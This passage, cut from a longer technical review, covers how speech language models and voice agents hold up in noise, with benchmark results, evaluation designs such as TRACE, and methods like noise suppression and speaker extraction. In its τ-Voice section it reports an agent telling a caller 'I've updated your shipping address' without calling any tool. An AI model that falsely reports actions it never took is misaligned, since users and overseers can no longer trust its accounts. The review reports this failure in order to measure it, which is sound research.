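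Li and colleagues didn't measure the representations, and their acoustic results cover 11 end-to-end models and no cascade. Their results in mild noise can't distinguish end-to-end models from cascades, because a good recogniser also makes few errors there. The suggestion fails in severe noise, because the 11 models lose on average more than half of their correct answers in babble at −5 dB.

VoiceBench includes cascades, but the systems differ in other ways besides design. The typed and spoken scores below are overall results out of 100, with no added distortion.

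| System | Speech encoder | Language model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Whisper-large-v3 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Whisper-large-v3 | LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained further | 72.6 | 39.0 |
| DiVA | Whisper-large-v3 | LLaMA-3-8B | 79.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen-7B | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| VITA | its own | Mixtral-8×7B | 74.5 | 36.3 |

The first four systems start with the same encoder and degrade in similar ways. When Chen and colleagues varied the speed, pitch and volume of the speech, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA had very similar curves despite their different language models. In the acoustic tests, the Whisper-based systems also degraded alike, while VITA differed from them. The encoder therefore seems to account for most of the differences in robustness, leaving only a small advantage that transcription could explain.

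LLaMA-Omni comes closest to having the same language model as the cascade, because both start from the same encoder and language model. But speech training weakened LLaMA-Omni's language model, which scores 9 points lower even on typed requests. The effect is also visible when the audio is clear but the model has to follow a speaker's correction, as in "What's the nocebo... I mean, the placebo phenomenon?" Such corrections lower the cascade's score by 0.13 points out of 5 and LLaMA-Omni's by 0.71. A lower score in a noise test could therefore come from the weaker language model rather than from poorer speech recognition.

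On the 199 requests in the robustness test, the cascade scores 4.68 out of 5 on clean speech and LLaMA-Omni scores 3.95. LLaMA-Omni also loses 34 points overall between typed and clean spoken requests, against 5 for the cascade, so most of its disadvantage exists before any noise is added. This disadvantage isn't inherent in end-to-end models, since GPT-4o-Audio scores 86.1 on spoken requests, only a point below the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o.

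### The experiment that would decide

A fair test would give both designs the same parts and change only the connection between them:

1. Take one speech encoder and one language model, and keep both unchanged.
2. In the cascade, let a decoder write a transcript from the encoder's output. In the end-to-end system, let a small adapter pass that output to the language model as vectors. Train the decoder and the adapter on the same recordings, with the same noise.
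3. Keep only questions that both systems answer correctly on clean speech, so that both start at 100%.
4. Add noise at several levels, including some below 0 dB, and compare the answers question by question.
5. Add a second cascade that also passes on the recogniser's alternative guesses. If it does better than the ordinary cascade, discarding "fifteen or fifty" was costing correct answers.

With $C$ for the cascade's score and $E$ for the end-to-end system's, the result is the difference between the two losses:

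$$D = (C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{noisy}}) - (E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{noisy}})$$

A clearly negative $D$ would mean that transcription helps preserve the correct answer, while a clearly positive $D$ would mean that it does harm. If $D$ is close to zero, the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of design.

Broader comparisons can't replace this test. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reviews recent evaluation campaigns in speech translation and reports that cascades again outperform direct systems across several language pairs and acoustic conditions. This result compares their accuracy but doesn't measure how much accuracy each design loses in noise.

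Billa's study comes closest to the deciding experiment because it matches the language models in three pairs: Whisper with Llama-3.1-8B against Ultravox, Whisper with Qwen2-7B against Qwen2-Audio, and Whisper with Phi-4-mini against Phi-4-Multimodal. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.65 when the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B to 0.78 when it used Ultravox's own language model, so some of the apparent difference between the designs had come from the language models.

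In babble at 0 dB, the cascade with Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the topic, sentiment and commonsense tasks, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense. This is the best current evidence that a cascade can be more robust, but the figures don't come from the matched pairs. The cascade also scored higher on clean speech than Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal on all three tasks.

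Ultravox and its matched cascade are the most useful pair for a follow-up, because their error rates on clean commonsense questions were statistically indistinguishable. Whisper has already transcribed the noisy recordings for the other cascade, so the follow-up would only require running Llama-3.1-8B on those transcripts.

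## Wrong actions and requests for clarification

A mishearing can do more harm when an agent acts on it than when an assistant only answers a question, because the user can ignore a wrong answer. If a courier company's agent mishears "fifteen" and enters "fifty" in the booking system, a van goes to the wrong house. The agent could instead ask the caller to repeat the number before booking, but most tests built on single questions give no credit for this. Testers therefore have to follow the whole conversation to judge how well an agent copes with bad sound.

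### Content, source and timing

Ivry and colleagues separate three decisions that damaged sound can disrupt: what the agent understands, whom it follows and when it acts. Mishearing a house number is an error of content. If the agent orders fifty items because a bystander called out "fifty", it has followed the wrong speaker, even though it recognised every word. If the customer says "fifty... sorry, fifteen" and the agent places the order during the pause, it has made an error of timing.

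When the agent acts depends on how it detects the end of the caller's turn. A simple detector treats the turn as finished after a fixed length of silence. If the limit is half a second and the caller pauses for 0.7 seconds before saying "sorry", the order goes out 0.2 seconds before the correction begins. A limit of one second would prevent this but add half a second to every reply.

Noise can make the detector register the end of a turn too late or too early. If a lorry passes just after the customer stops talking, the detector may classify the sound as speech, leaving the customer waiting in silence for a reply. Loud, steady noise may mask a quiet "sorry", so that an unfinished request looks complete. If the system has already placed the order, recognising the correction later doesn't undo it. Ivry and colleagues cite Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, a test in which an early tool call can keep an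 outdated destination after the speaker has corrected it.

### Whole phone calls in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms. In a typical task, a caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The tasks come from an existing text benchmark, so text and voice scores are directly comparable. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the caller the required information.

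GPT-4.1 generates the caller's words, and a synthesiser converts them to speech. The caller and the agent can talk at the same time. The agents are end-to-end systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026.

In text, GPT-5 completes 85% of the tasks. The best voice agent, xAI's, completes 51% with clean audio and 38% in realistic conditions. OpenAI's falls from 49% to 35% and Google's from 31% to 26%. The larger gap, 34 points, therefore opens before the testers add any noise. Part of it reflects reasoning ability rather than hearing, since GPT-4.1, a text model without extended reasoning, completes only 54%. (The "clean" calls also pass through a simulated telephone line sampled at 8,000 Hz, so they are clean only by the standards of a phone call.)

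The further 13 points are not the effect of acoustics alone. The realistic condition combines three changes:

- damaged sound, with background noise about 15 dB below the voice, a louder burst such as a car horn or a barking dog about once a minute, occasional muffling, and dropouts of 150 milliseconds;
- accents from several parts of the world instead of American ones;
- livelier turn-taking, in which callers interrupt, cough, murmur "mm-hmm" and say "hold on" to someone else.

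Ray and colleagues also tested each change separately on the retail tasks. The table gives the percentage that each agent completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Damaged sound only | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Turn-taking only | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Damaged sound did the least harm, reducing the three agents' combined successes by 12 across 342 calls, compared with 35 for accents and 25 for turn-taking. Some of those 12 may be due to chance. xAI's agent completed four more calls with difficult turn-taking than without it, which is hard to explain except by luck, and no agent lost more than five successful calls to damaged sound. OpenAI's clean retail score was 71% in the main results but 68% over two pooled runs. If the main result is one of those two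 runs, the other scored about 65%, so repeating a condition can change a score by more than damaged sound did.

The small loss fits the results on single questions, where accuracy hardly changes at 15 dB. τ-Voice has no steady noise as loud as the speaker's voice, so the result doesn't show whether these agents would cope with traffic that loud.

Two annotators then looked for the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. Of these calls, 48 came from tasks that most of the agents completed with clean audio but not in realistic conditions. The agent misheard something in 16 of the 48 and reasoned wrongly in another 16. In six it made something up. For example, one agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. The simulated caller was at fault in five. Agents most often had trouble verifying the caller's identity, because they got names and email addresses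 wrong even when callers spelled them out. They then couldn't look up the account, so the rest of the task failed too.

### Later scores

These results are already out of date. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the benchmark developers' own page, reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 reached 67% in April 2026, up from 30% for the best voice model of August 2025. Sierra credits the latest gain of 29 points in about two months to explicit reasoning, which is plausible because many of the earlier failures were reasoning errors.

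Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured a lower τ-Voice score for the same model, 52.1%, and 39.8% for OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Different caller voices may explain the 15-point gap between the two scores for the same model, since Sierra keeps its official voices private and offers a script that generates equivalents.

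The published scores of newer models don't extend this series. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), an October announcement, gives the model 86.9 on an Artificial Analysis index that combines τ-Voice with other tests. Its "task success rate" of 94.8% comes from separate head-to-head calls, so it isn't comparable with the 67%. The Chinese version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, now uses τ-Voice 2.0, whose scores may not be comparable with those from the original benchmark.

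### Café noise in EVA-Bench

*EVA-Bench* isolates the effect of noise better, because one of its conditions adds coffee-shop sound and changes nothing else. Twelve systems handled 90 simulated calls, three times each, about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support. As in τ-Voice, a call counts as complete only if the database ends in exactly the correct state.

Café noise lowered task completion, scored from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.04 for the three end-to-end systems, about the same as in τ-Voice's retail test. It lowered the seven cascades' scores by 0.10 on average, though some cascades were much more robust than others. Accents alone also lowered the cascades' average by 0.10, and noise and accents together lowered it by 0.19, so the two effects were roughly additive. The end-to-end systems' average fell by at most 0.05, even with both.

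The advantage of end-to-end systems here differs from the result in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, where a cascade was more robust to babble. But that study had no task like a support call, where success can depend on a single confirmation code. Across the cascades in *EVA-Bench*, average accuracy in transcribing names, codes and dates correlated at 0.93 with task completion, even without noise. Systems that got fewer than 70% of these items right completed 37% of their tasks, and the others completed 60%. A correlation across only seven cascades can't prove that transcription was the cause, but we would expect it if a single wrong character blocks a task.

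Noise also lowered the turn-taking score, which falls when an agent interrupts or leaves long silences, by 0.12 for cascades and 0.076 for end-to-end systems. This is more direct evidence about noise than τ-Voice's turn-taking condition, which changed the callers' behavior but kept the background quiet.

### Noisy requests for tools

*From Text to Voice* examines tool calls more closely. It takes 613 requests from two text benchmarks and converts each one to speech using three synthesisers with two voices each. The correct tool call stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the switch to speech or from chance.

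Switching from text to spoken requests lowered scores on the benchmark that checks the details of each call by 2.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Omni. Adding noise from cars, cafés and kitchens made only a modest difference, although this comparison covers only Qwen3-Omni and stops at 5 dB. Qwen3-Omni lost far more, 24.6 points, when a language model made the text requests ambiguous, for example by replacing an airport's name with "this airport", even though the conversation so far still showed which airport it was.

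Two experts also checked whether the study's clips preserved the request, a step most robustness tests lack. They listened to 300 clips, half of them noisy, and judged that 97.7% of the clean clips and 94.3% of the noisy ones did. Most of the noisy requests were therefore recoverable, so a model that got them wrong had room to improve.

When a model got a tool call right from text but wrong from speech, the most common error was a wrong value, such as a misheard date, in an otherwise correct call. Wrong values made up 57% of these failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In another 26% to 37%, the model wrongly decided whether to use a tool at all.

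Some of these failures do not come from the sound. Qwen3-Omni failed this way on 329 of 1,878 spoken requests (17.5%), but its average score fell by only 1.8 points. Although the two measures differ slightly, many other requests must have changed from wrong to right to offset these failures. The models' outputs were also partly random, so two runs on the same text would have differed too.

The second benchmark tests whether a model avoids calling a tool when it shouldn't, for instance because it should first ask for a missing detail. A model that fails might book a delivery without a house number. Qwen3-Omni wrongly called a tool in 56% of these cases, Gemini in 41% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 in 27%.

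### Do models ask when a word is missing?

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested whether a model detects that a word it needs is missing. In one recording, two people discuss food, the second says "I like steak the most," and the model has to answer a written question about that person's favourite food. The researchers covered "steak" with noise in one copy and an unimportant word in another, so the question was unanswerable only for the first copy.

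GPT-4o scored the replies to the unanswerable copies, giving 1 for identifying the gap and asking for clarification, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The table shows this repair score as a percentage, next to accuracy on recordings that still contained the answer.

| Model | Short dialogues: accuracy | Short dialogues: repair | Longer passages: accuracy | Longer passages: repair |
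|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 40.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 10.1 |

A model that answers accurately may not notice when information is missing. Qwen2.5-Omni answers more than three quarters of the short dialogues correctly but hardly ever reacts when the answer is missing. In a recording where noise hid the name of a speaker's favourite city, the models named another plausible city. The repair score should be read alongside accuracy because, as Qwen2-Audio shows, a model that can't do the task will often fail to answer anyway.

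Most models did better when Huang and colleagues masked a longer stretch around the missing word. The courier's customer faces the harder case, because a dropout that removes only "fifteen" leaves a fluent sentence around a short gap. Telling the models to transcribe the audio first helped only a little, and not consistently.

These scores probably understate how often a phone agent would ask for clarification. The models were instructed to answer written questions about other people's conversations, and they could not ask either speaker to repeat anything. "The food is not identifiable" is a sensible reply in that setting, but it may earn only half a mark. Asking is more natural on a call, where the person who said "fifteen" can repeat it. Naming a city that nobody mentioned is still a failure in both settings.

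After asking for clarification, the agent still has to understand the reply. Many cascades in *EVA-Bench* often failed to respond to short utterances and spelled-out text, which are what callers say when an agent asks for a number or a name. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the post that launched τ-Voice, describes a caller whose "yes" is lost in the noise, so the agent asks repeatedly.

### TRACE

Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure that follows the conversation from the damaged word to the final order. Its name, TRACE, stands for its five steps, which they illustrate with the courier request:

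1. **Task.** Define success and forbid certain actions. The goal is one active order for 15 Oak Street. The agent may not place a wrong order, even if it cancels it later, and may not order before it has obtained the address.
2. **Recording.** Take a recording of "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and mark where "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** Make a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen", as in a brief network dropout. Check that nothing else the agent can access reveals the number.
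4. **Comparison.** Run the same agent on both versions, each time in a fresh conversation. If the simulated caller would answer a question in one run, it must do so in the other.
5. **Effects.** Score whether the agent reached the goal, broke a rule and recovered from any misunderstanding, and count the caller's extra turns.

A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal without a violation. The table shows how this works in five possible conversations.

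| Audio | What happens | Goal | Violation | Recovery | Success | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Agent orders correctly | Yes | No | Not attempted | Yes | 0 |
| Number silenced | Agent asks, caller replies, agent orders correctly | Yes | No | Completed | Yes | 1 |
| Original | Agent orders wrongly, caller objects, agent replaces the order | Yes | Yes | Completed | No | 1 |
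| Number silenced | Agent asks, caller gives up | No | No | Incomplete | No | 1 |
| Number silenced | Agent guesses "fifteen" and orders | Yes | Yes | Not attempted | No | 0 |

Ivry and colleagues then imagine ten recordings, each run in both versions. Success falls from 90% to 60%, violations rise from 10% to 20%, and the average number of extra turns rises from 0.1 to 0.8. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the calculation.

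The imaginary calls do show what a check of the final order would miss. All ten calls with the original audio end with the right order, but in one the agent first placed an order for the wrong address and had to cancel it. Of the four failures with the number silenced, two happened because the agent guessed. In the other two, the agent behaved properly but the caller gave up. A company would want to fix the guessing by changing the agent's rules, and perhaps keep callers from giving up by having the agent ask a shorter question, such as "What is the street number?"

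No agent could get the number from the recording, because the word is silenced, so this tests how well agents recover missing information rather than how well they hear. The callers' replies have no added noise. On a real call, the lorry noise that masked the first "fifteen" may also mask the second, so recovery rates from this design are probably too high.

### The correct guess

In the last row of the table, the agent guesses the number without asking the caller, and the parcel arrives at the right house. TRACE still counts the call as a failure, which may seem harsh because the caller got what they wanted.

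The argument for the rule is that the agent could not have known it was right. If Oak Street has a hundred houses and nothing favours one of them, a guess is correct once in a hundred calls, and the same behaviour sends the other 99 parcels to the wrong house. A test that rewards the lucky guess therefore rewards a policy that is usually wrong. It could do so repeatedly if every recording in the test said "fifteen" and the agent happened to favour that number.

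The objection has more force when the guess rests on evidence. Suppose the customer has sent every previous parcel to 15 Oak Street. A human clerk might reasonably fill in the number. If $q$ is the probability that the guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong delivery and $c$ the cost of a question that settles the matter, guessing is better on average when

$$(1-q)\,L < c$$

If a wrong delivery is as much trouble as 50 questions, the agent should guess only when it is more than 98% sure. The recogniser in the earlier example is right 90% of the time when it writes "fifty", which is well below that threshold. For a request to play a song, where a mistake might be as much trouble as two questions, 50% is enough.

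TRACE allows for some of this, because it requires clarification only if neither the recording nor the context determines the number. The tester must still decide how much evidence is enough to determine it. The inequality suggests a reasonable approach, which is that the tester should set the threshold before the run, based on how harmful a mistake would be, and apply it whether or not the guess turns out to be right. Varying the house number across recordings would then distinguish agents that use evidence from agents that are lucky. An agent that is fairly sure can also ask "Fifteen, as last time?", which the caller can answer in one word.

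Other benchmarks would score the lucky agent differently. τ-Voice would normally pass it, because the database ends up correct. *EVA-Bench* would also mark the task as complete, but it has a second score for whether the agent's actions had a basis in what the caller said. For a cascade, the judge gets the same transcript as the language model, so the agent should score lower for guessing a house number that the transcript lacks. For an end-to-end system, the judge gets the words the caller was meant to say, which include "fifteen", so it would probably accept the same guess.

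## Ways to make systems more robust

Engineers can make a speech language model more robust by cleaning the audio before the model receives it, training the speech encoder or the language model on degraded speech, or adding a camera that films the speaker's lips.

### Noise suppression

A typical noise suppressor works on a spectrogram. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) describes one, MetricGAN+. A neural network gives each cell of the spectrogram a number, close to 1 where it detects speech and close to 0 where it detects noise. The software multiplies the cells by these numbers, together called a *mask*, and converts the result back to sound. Training rewards the network for high scores on measures of how good and how intelligible speech sounds to people.

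Noise suppression designed for human listeners may not suit speech recognisers. Chondhekar and colleagues took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and made nine noisy versions of each. They transcribed all of them with Whisper, Parakeet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a specialised medical model, with and without MetricGAN+ noise suppression. Suppression raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. In hospital noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on the original recordings, error rates rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

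Another suppressor also made speech recognition worse. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) cleaned noisy English speech with SAM-Audio, a large model that separates sounds. Cleaning brought 72% of the recordings closer to the clean originals by a standard signal measure, but a small version of Whisper got 21.7% of the words wrong after cleaning, up from 10.5% before.

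Noise suppression can also make speech language models less accurate. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixed requests with classroom sounds such as ticking, coughing and typing. With four sounds, each as strong as the voice, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 14.6%. DeepFilterNet, a modern neural suppressor, raised it to 32.6% and lowered accuracy on spoken arithmetic from 26% to 18%. Suppression helped in a few cases. With only one background sound, DeepFilterNet raised the score for answering questions about spoken passages from 78.7 to 81.3 out of 100.

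### Why cleaning can hurt, and when it helps

The usual explanation is that suppressors remove faint parts of speech and add artefacts that were absent from the recognisers' training data. The experiments above don't isolate the cause, but the spectrogram's logarithmic scale makes this explanation plausible. Most models tolerate a low-pass filter well, which lowers a frequency band by the same amount throughout a recording, but a suppressor's mask changes from moment to moment. If the mask multiplies the cells around the *f* of "fifteen" by 0.01, their level drops by 40 dB, and the encoder may treat the gap as silence. Without suppression, the encoder would receive a noisy *f*, and its training included plenty of noisy speech.

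In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of noise suppression depends on the noise and on the recogniser. They trained a suppressor on one collection of noisy speech, then tested it on new recordings from that collection and on real recordings from buses, cafés and streets. The table gives word error rates in percent.

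| Recogniser and recordings | Raw | Cleaned | Blend of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, similar to the suppressor's training data | 3.12 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| Whisper, real noisy places | 6.48 | 15.75 | 5.86 |
| Wav2Vec2, similar to the suppressor's training data | 11.39 | 8.09 | 7.61 |
| Wav2Vec2, real noisy places | 42.24 | 30.91 | 24.03 |

Cleaning the audio with a noise suppressor helped Whisper only when the noise resembled the suppressor's training noise. Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser that performs poorly in noise, benefited whether or not the noise was similar. Its error rate before cleaning was 42%, compared with Whisper's 6%, so it had far more room to improve.

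The last column comes from a simple compromise, which adds the raw recording $y$ and the cleaned one $\hat{x}$ in proportion to the recogniser's confidence in each:

$$\bar{x} = w\,y + (1-w)\,\hat{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{conf}(y)}{\text{conf}(y) + \text{conf}(\hat{x})}$$

Blending the raw and cleaned audio with equal weights turns a mask value of $m$ into $(1+m)/2$, provided the suppressor leaves the phase unchanged. No time-frequency cell then loses more than 6 dB, even where the suppressor would have removed it entirely. However, the recogniser has to process each recording three times, in raw, cleaned and blended form. With a poorer suppressor, the blend was slightly worse than the raw audio (an error rate of 6.60% against 6.48% for Whisper in real noise).

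Blending also helps Qwen3-Omni, a current speech language model. In *Focus Then Listen*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave it equal parts of raw and separated audio. Its word error rate fell from 7.04% to 5.97% at −5 dB and barely changed on clean speech, from 2.16% to 2.23%. Better separation didn't always improve recognition, though. With another model, Audio Flamingo 3, the separator with the slightly better signal score led to more transcription errors.

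Speech enhancement can also change how a model judges a voice. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), audio language models had to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. Enhancement substantially changed their judgements but did not consistently improve them. An assistant that responds to hesitation or tone of voice could have the same problem.

Many computers suppress noise by default before applications receive the sound, so a developer may be using a suppressor without choosing to. Ivry and colleagues recommend testing an agent on the same original and damaged recordings with the front end on and off, and comparing task success and delay.

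### Echo removal and microphone arrays

*Dereverberation* removes a room's late echoes. One common method predicts the current sound in each frequency band from sound at least a few hundredths of a second older, then subtracts the prediction. This works because late echoes, unlike new speech, are largely predictable from earlier speech. In the toy room, where a single half-strength echo arrives two samples late, the microphone recorded 4, 2, 2, 1. If we subtract from each sample half of the restored sample two steps earlier, we get back 4, 2, 0, 0.

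In practice, software that removes echo has to estimate the room's echoes from the recording, and a 2.4-second request contains little audio for that estimate. Removing echo could improve results only slightly on TELEVAL, where echo alone does hardly any harm, but it could help much more on VocalBench or wherever echo and noise occur together.

An array of microphones can improve the signal-to-noise ratio without a mask. The simplest method, *delay-and-sum beamforming*, shifts the recordings so that the user's voice lines up in all of them, then averages them. The voice keeps its strength, and noise that differs between microphones partly cancels. With four microphones and fully independent noise, the noise power falls to a quarter, which improves the ratio by 6 dB. In loud babble, a 5 dB difference can change Qwen3-Omni's score on TELEVAL by nearly 27 points. The real gain is usually smaller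 than 6 dB, because low-frequency noise is nearly identical at microphones a few centimetres apart and doesn't average out.

The device also has to aim its beam correctly, because a badly aimed beam can muffle the user's voice. Suppose two microphones are 10 centimetres apart and the software assumes that the user is straight ahead, but the user is off to one side, in line with both microphones. The voice reaches one microphone 0.29 milliseconds after the other, so averaging the two recordings leaves 200 Hz almost unchanged but cancels 1,715 Hz completely.

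### Extracting the user's voice

A *target speaker extractor* receives the mixture and a short sample of the user's voice, called an *enrolment*, and outputs only that voice. Unlike noise suppression, it uses information that the recogniser lacks, because the enrolment identifies the user's voice.

The gains are therefore much larger. In *Phonology-Aware Speaker Extraction Frontend for Audio LLMs*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) mixed pairs of speakers in eight languages and placed a small extractor in front of an unchanged Qwen3-Omni. The extractor cut the average word error rate from 38.5% to 14.6%. The rate for the clean voice alone was 8.3%, so the extractor removed about four fifths of the errors added by the second speaker. Accuracy at picking out specific details from a request rose from 20% to 54%, compared with 68% for the clean voice.

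Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni instead of using the extractor gave a slightly higher word error rate, 15.4%, but better accuracy on details, 58%. The extractor's practical advantage is that it works without retraining the large model. All the test mixtures were simulated and had only two speakers, so results in a crowded room could be much worse.

An extractor can also pick out the wrong person's voice. If it extracts the voice of the colleague who said "cancel the Elm Street one", the assistant receives a clear instruction with no sign that it came from someone else. *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction* (2026) describes a safeguard that produces five versions of the extracted voice and keeps the one most consistent with the enrolment. Producing several versions takes more computing time.

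Visitors to a home usually haven't enrolled their voices, so *Wake-Cue-ASR* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the wake word to identify the speaker instead. The model receives the text of the wake word, finds where someone says it in the mixture, and follows that voice. It then transcribes the next command, or outputs a rejection marker if that command comes from somebody else. On a difficult smart-home test, the model had a character error rate of 16.15% and rejected 91.56% of the cases it should have rejected.

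Most of the work lay in the training data. To make an example in which one person says the wake word and another gives the command, a developer can join two recordings, but the model may then learn to detect the join instead of the change of voice. Mei and colleagues therefore controlled the silences, durations and recording conditions in matching and mismatching examples. (Training against bystanders' interruptions ran into a similar problem until the researchers added one-voice counterexamples.)

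Extraction is the wrong method when the user wants the assistant to use what other people say. In the cookout example, it would remove the neighbour's comment about the nine o'clock limit.

### Better encoders and distorted training data

Chen and colleagues compared assistants released in 2024 and concluded that the speech encoder "plays a decisive role" in robustness. This suggests starting from a strong pretrained encoder such as Whisper's, which learned from 680,000 hours of varied web audio. The comparison was partly confounded, because the Mini-Omni models combined a smaller encoder with a tiny language model, and either could explain their low scores. A strong encoder is also not enough on its own. GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer derives from Whisper, yet the model lost about three quarters of its margin above the minimum score when VocalBench added reverberation.

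To make an encoder or a whole model more robust, developers commonly train it on artificially damaged copies of speech:

1. Collect clean recordings with correct transcripts or answers. Set aside some speakers, rooms and kinds of distortion for testing.
2. Each time a recording comes up in training, choose a distortion and its strength at random, and leave a share of the recordings clean.
3. Apply the damage in its natural order: room echo, noise and other voices, then clipping or filtering, then network losses along with whatever the receiving software does to fill the gaps.
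4. Keep the correct answer as the target if the request is still recoverable. If the damage has destroyed a necessary word, make the target a request to repeat it. Otherwise the model learns to guess.
5. Test on clean speech as well as on the distortions set aside in step 1.

Godiva, Kim and Ro (2026), in *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement*, describe one way to do step 2. They leave 20% of recordings clean, add environmental sound to 40% and add other people's speech to 40%, at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB. They first took the interfering voices from a different collection than the target speech, so the model could have learned to tell the two collections apart by their sound. To address this, they trained it further with one to four competing speakers from the target's own collection.

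Fine-tuning can improve a model on one kind of speech but make it worse on another. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests Whisper on speech that a motor disorder has made harder to understand. Enhancing the audio helped the original model, but fine-tuning helped far more, and enhancement generally did not improve the fine-tuned model further. On one of the two datasets, however, the fine-tuned model became substantially worse at transcribing typical speech.

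### Tokens that stay the same in noise

Models that read discrete tokens can use a tokenizer designed to keep its tokens stable under noise. Song and colleagues' tokenizer represents each moment of sound with 13 binary values. Five parallel branches each compute all 13, and a majority vote decides each value. During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy copy of the sound while the others receive the clean one, and the training objective penalises disagreement among them.

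Voting on individual values can recover the correct token even when most branches got it wrong. In one example, noise changed the token in three of the five branches, but each of its 13 values was wrong in at most two branches, so the vote restored them all.

Song and colleagues found that noise changed 10.2% of tokens with their tokenizer, which takes a majority vote across branches, compared with 26.2% for the most stable tokenizer of the same type. The branches' errors evidently aren't independent, since the branches share an encoder and a noisy recording. If the errors were independent and noise flipped each value in a branch with a 2% chance, the majority would be wrong for only 0.008% of values, and about 0.1% of tokens would change, compared with nearly a quarter without voting. The tokenizer by Van Niekerk and colleagues, which discards speaker and recording information, had about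 half as many changed tokens as other tokenizers.

Language models still make many errors with stable tokens. On real noisy recordings from the CHiME-4 collection, a language model trained with Song and colleagues' tokens got 35.9% of the words wrong, compared with 51.1% with GLM-4-Voice's tokens. Whisper got only 6.5% wrong on raw recordings from the same collection in the blending experiment. The systems differ in more than their tokens, but a developer who mainly needs accurate words would do better with Whisper. Changing the tokenizer also requires training the language model on the new tokens.

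### Training the language model

A developer can also train the language model to answer correctly when the recording of a request is damaged. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the same model. The first copy receives the noisy recording and writes several answers. The second stays fixed, receives the clean recording, and predicts the next word at each point in those answers. If the first copy is more likely to write "fifty" where the second is more likely to write "fifteen", training makes the first copy more likely to write "fifteen". Training also rewards correct answers, so the first copy gains less from imitating the second's mistakes.

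Across questions about speech, music and other sounds at −10 dB, this method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9%. Its accuracy on clean audio also rose, from 76.6% to 77.6%. Most of the gain in noise came from questions about environmental sounds. On speech, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 2.1 points, MiniCPM-o gained 1.2 and Step-Audio-2-mini lost 0.1. Four other methods, which suppress noise in the audio or in the model's internal vectors, did worse. They lowered accuracy on speech in 11 of 12 combinations of method and model.

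The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to damage other than added noise, so a model trained this way may still fail on distortions that weren't in its training data. The test is also a weak measure of how well the model uses audio, because accuracy fell by only 3.1 to 6.4 points when Luo and colleagues replaced the recordings with silence or unrelated audio. The model must therefore be answering many of these questions without relevant sound.

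In a cascade, the recogniser can pass several candidate transcripts to the language model instead of one. If the candidates include both "fifteen Oak Street" and "fifty Oak Street", the language model can check them against a saved address or ask the user which is correct. But it might also replace a correct but unusual street name with a more familiar one, so evaluations should measure errors on names and numbers as well as average word error rate.

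A recogniser's confidence is an unreliable way to choose between transcripts. In the blending study, Li, Liu and colleagues also tried transcribing the raw and cleaned recordings separately and keeping the transcript with the higher confidence. Parakeet's two transcripts differed in accuracy for 1,099 recordings, and for 240 of those (22%) it was more confident in the worse one. For Whisper in real noise, choosing by confidence gave an error rate of 7.55%, higher than the 6.48% from always using the raw recording.

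### Watching the speaker's lips

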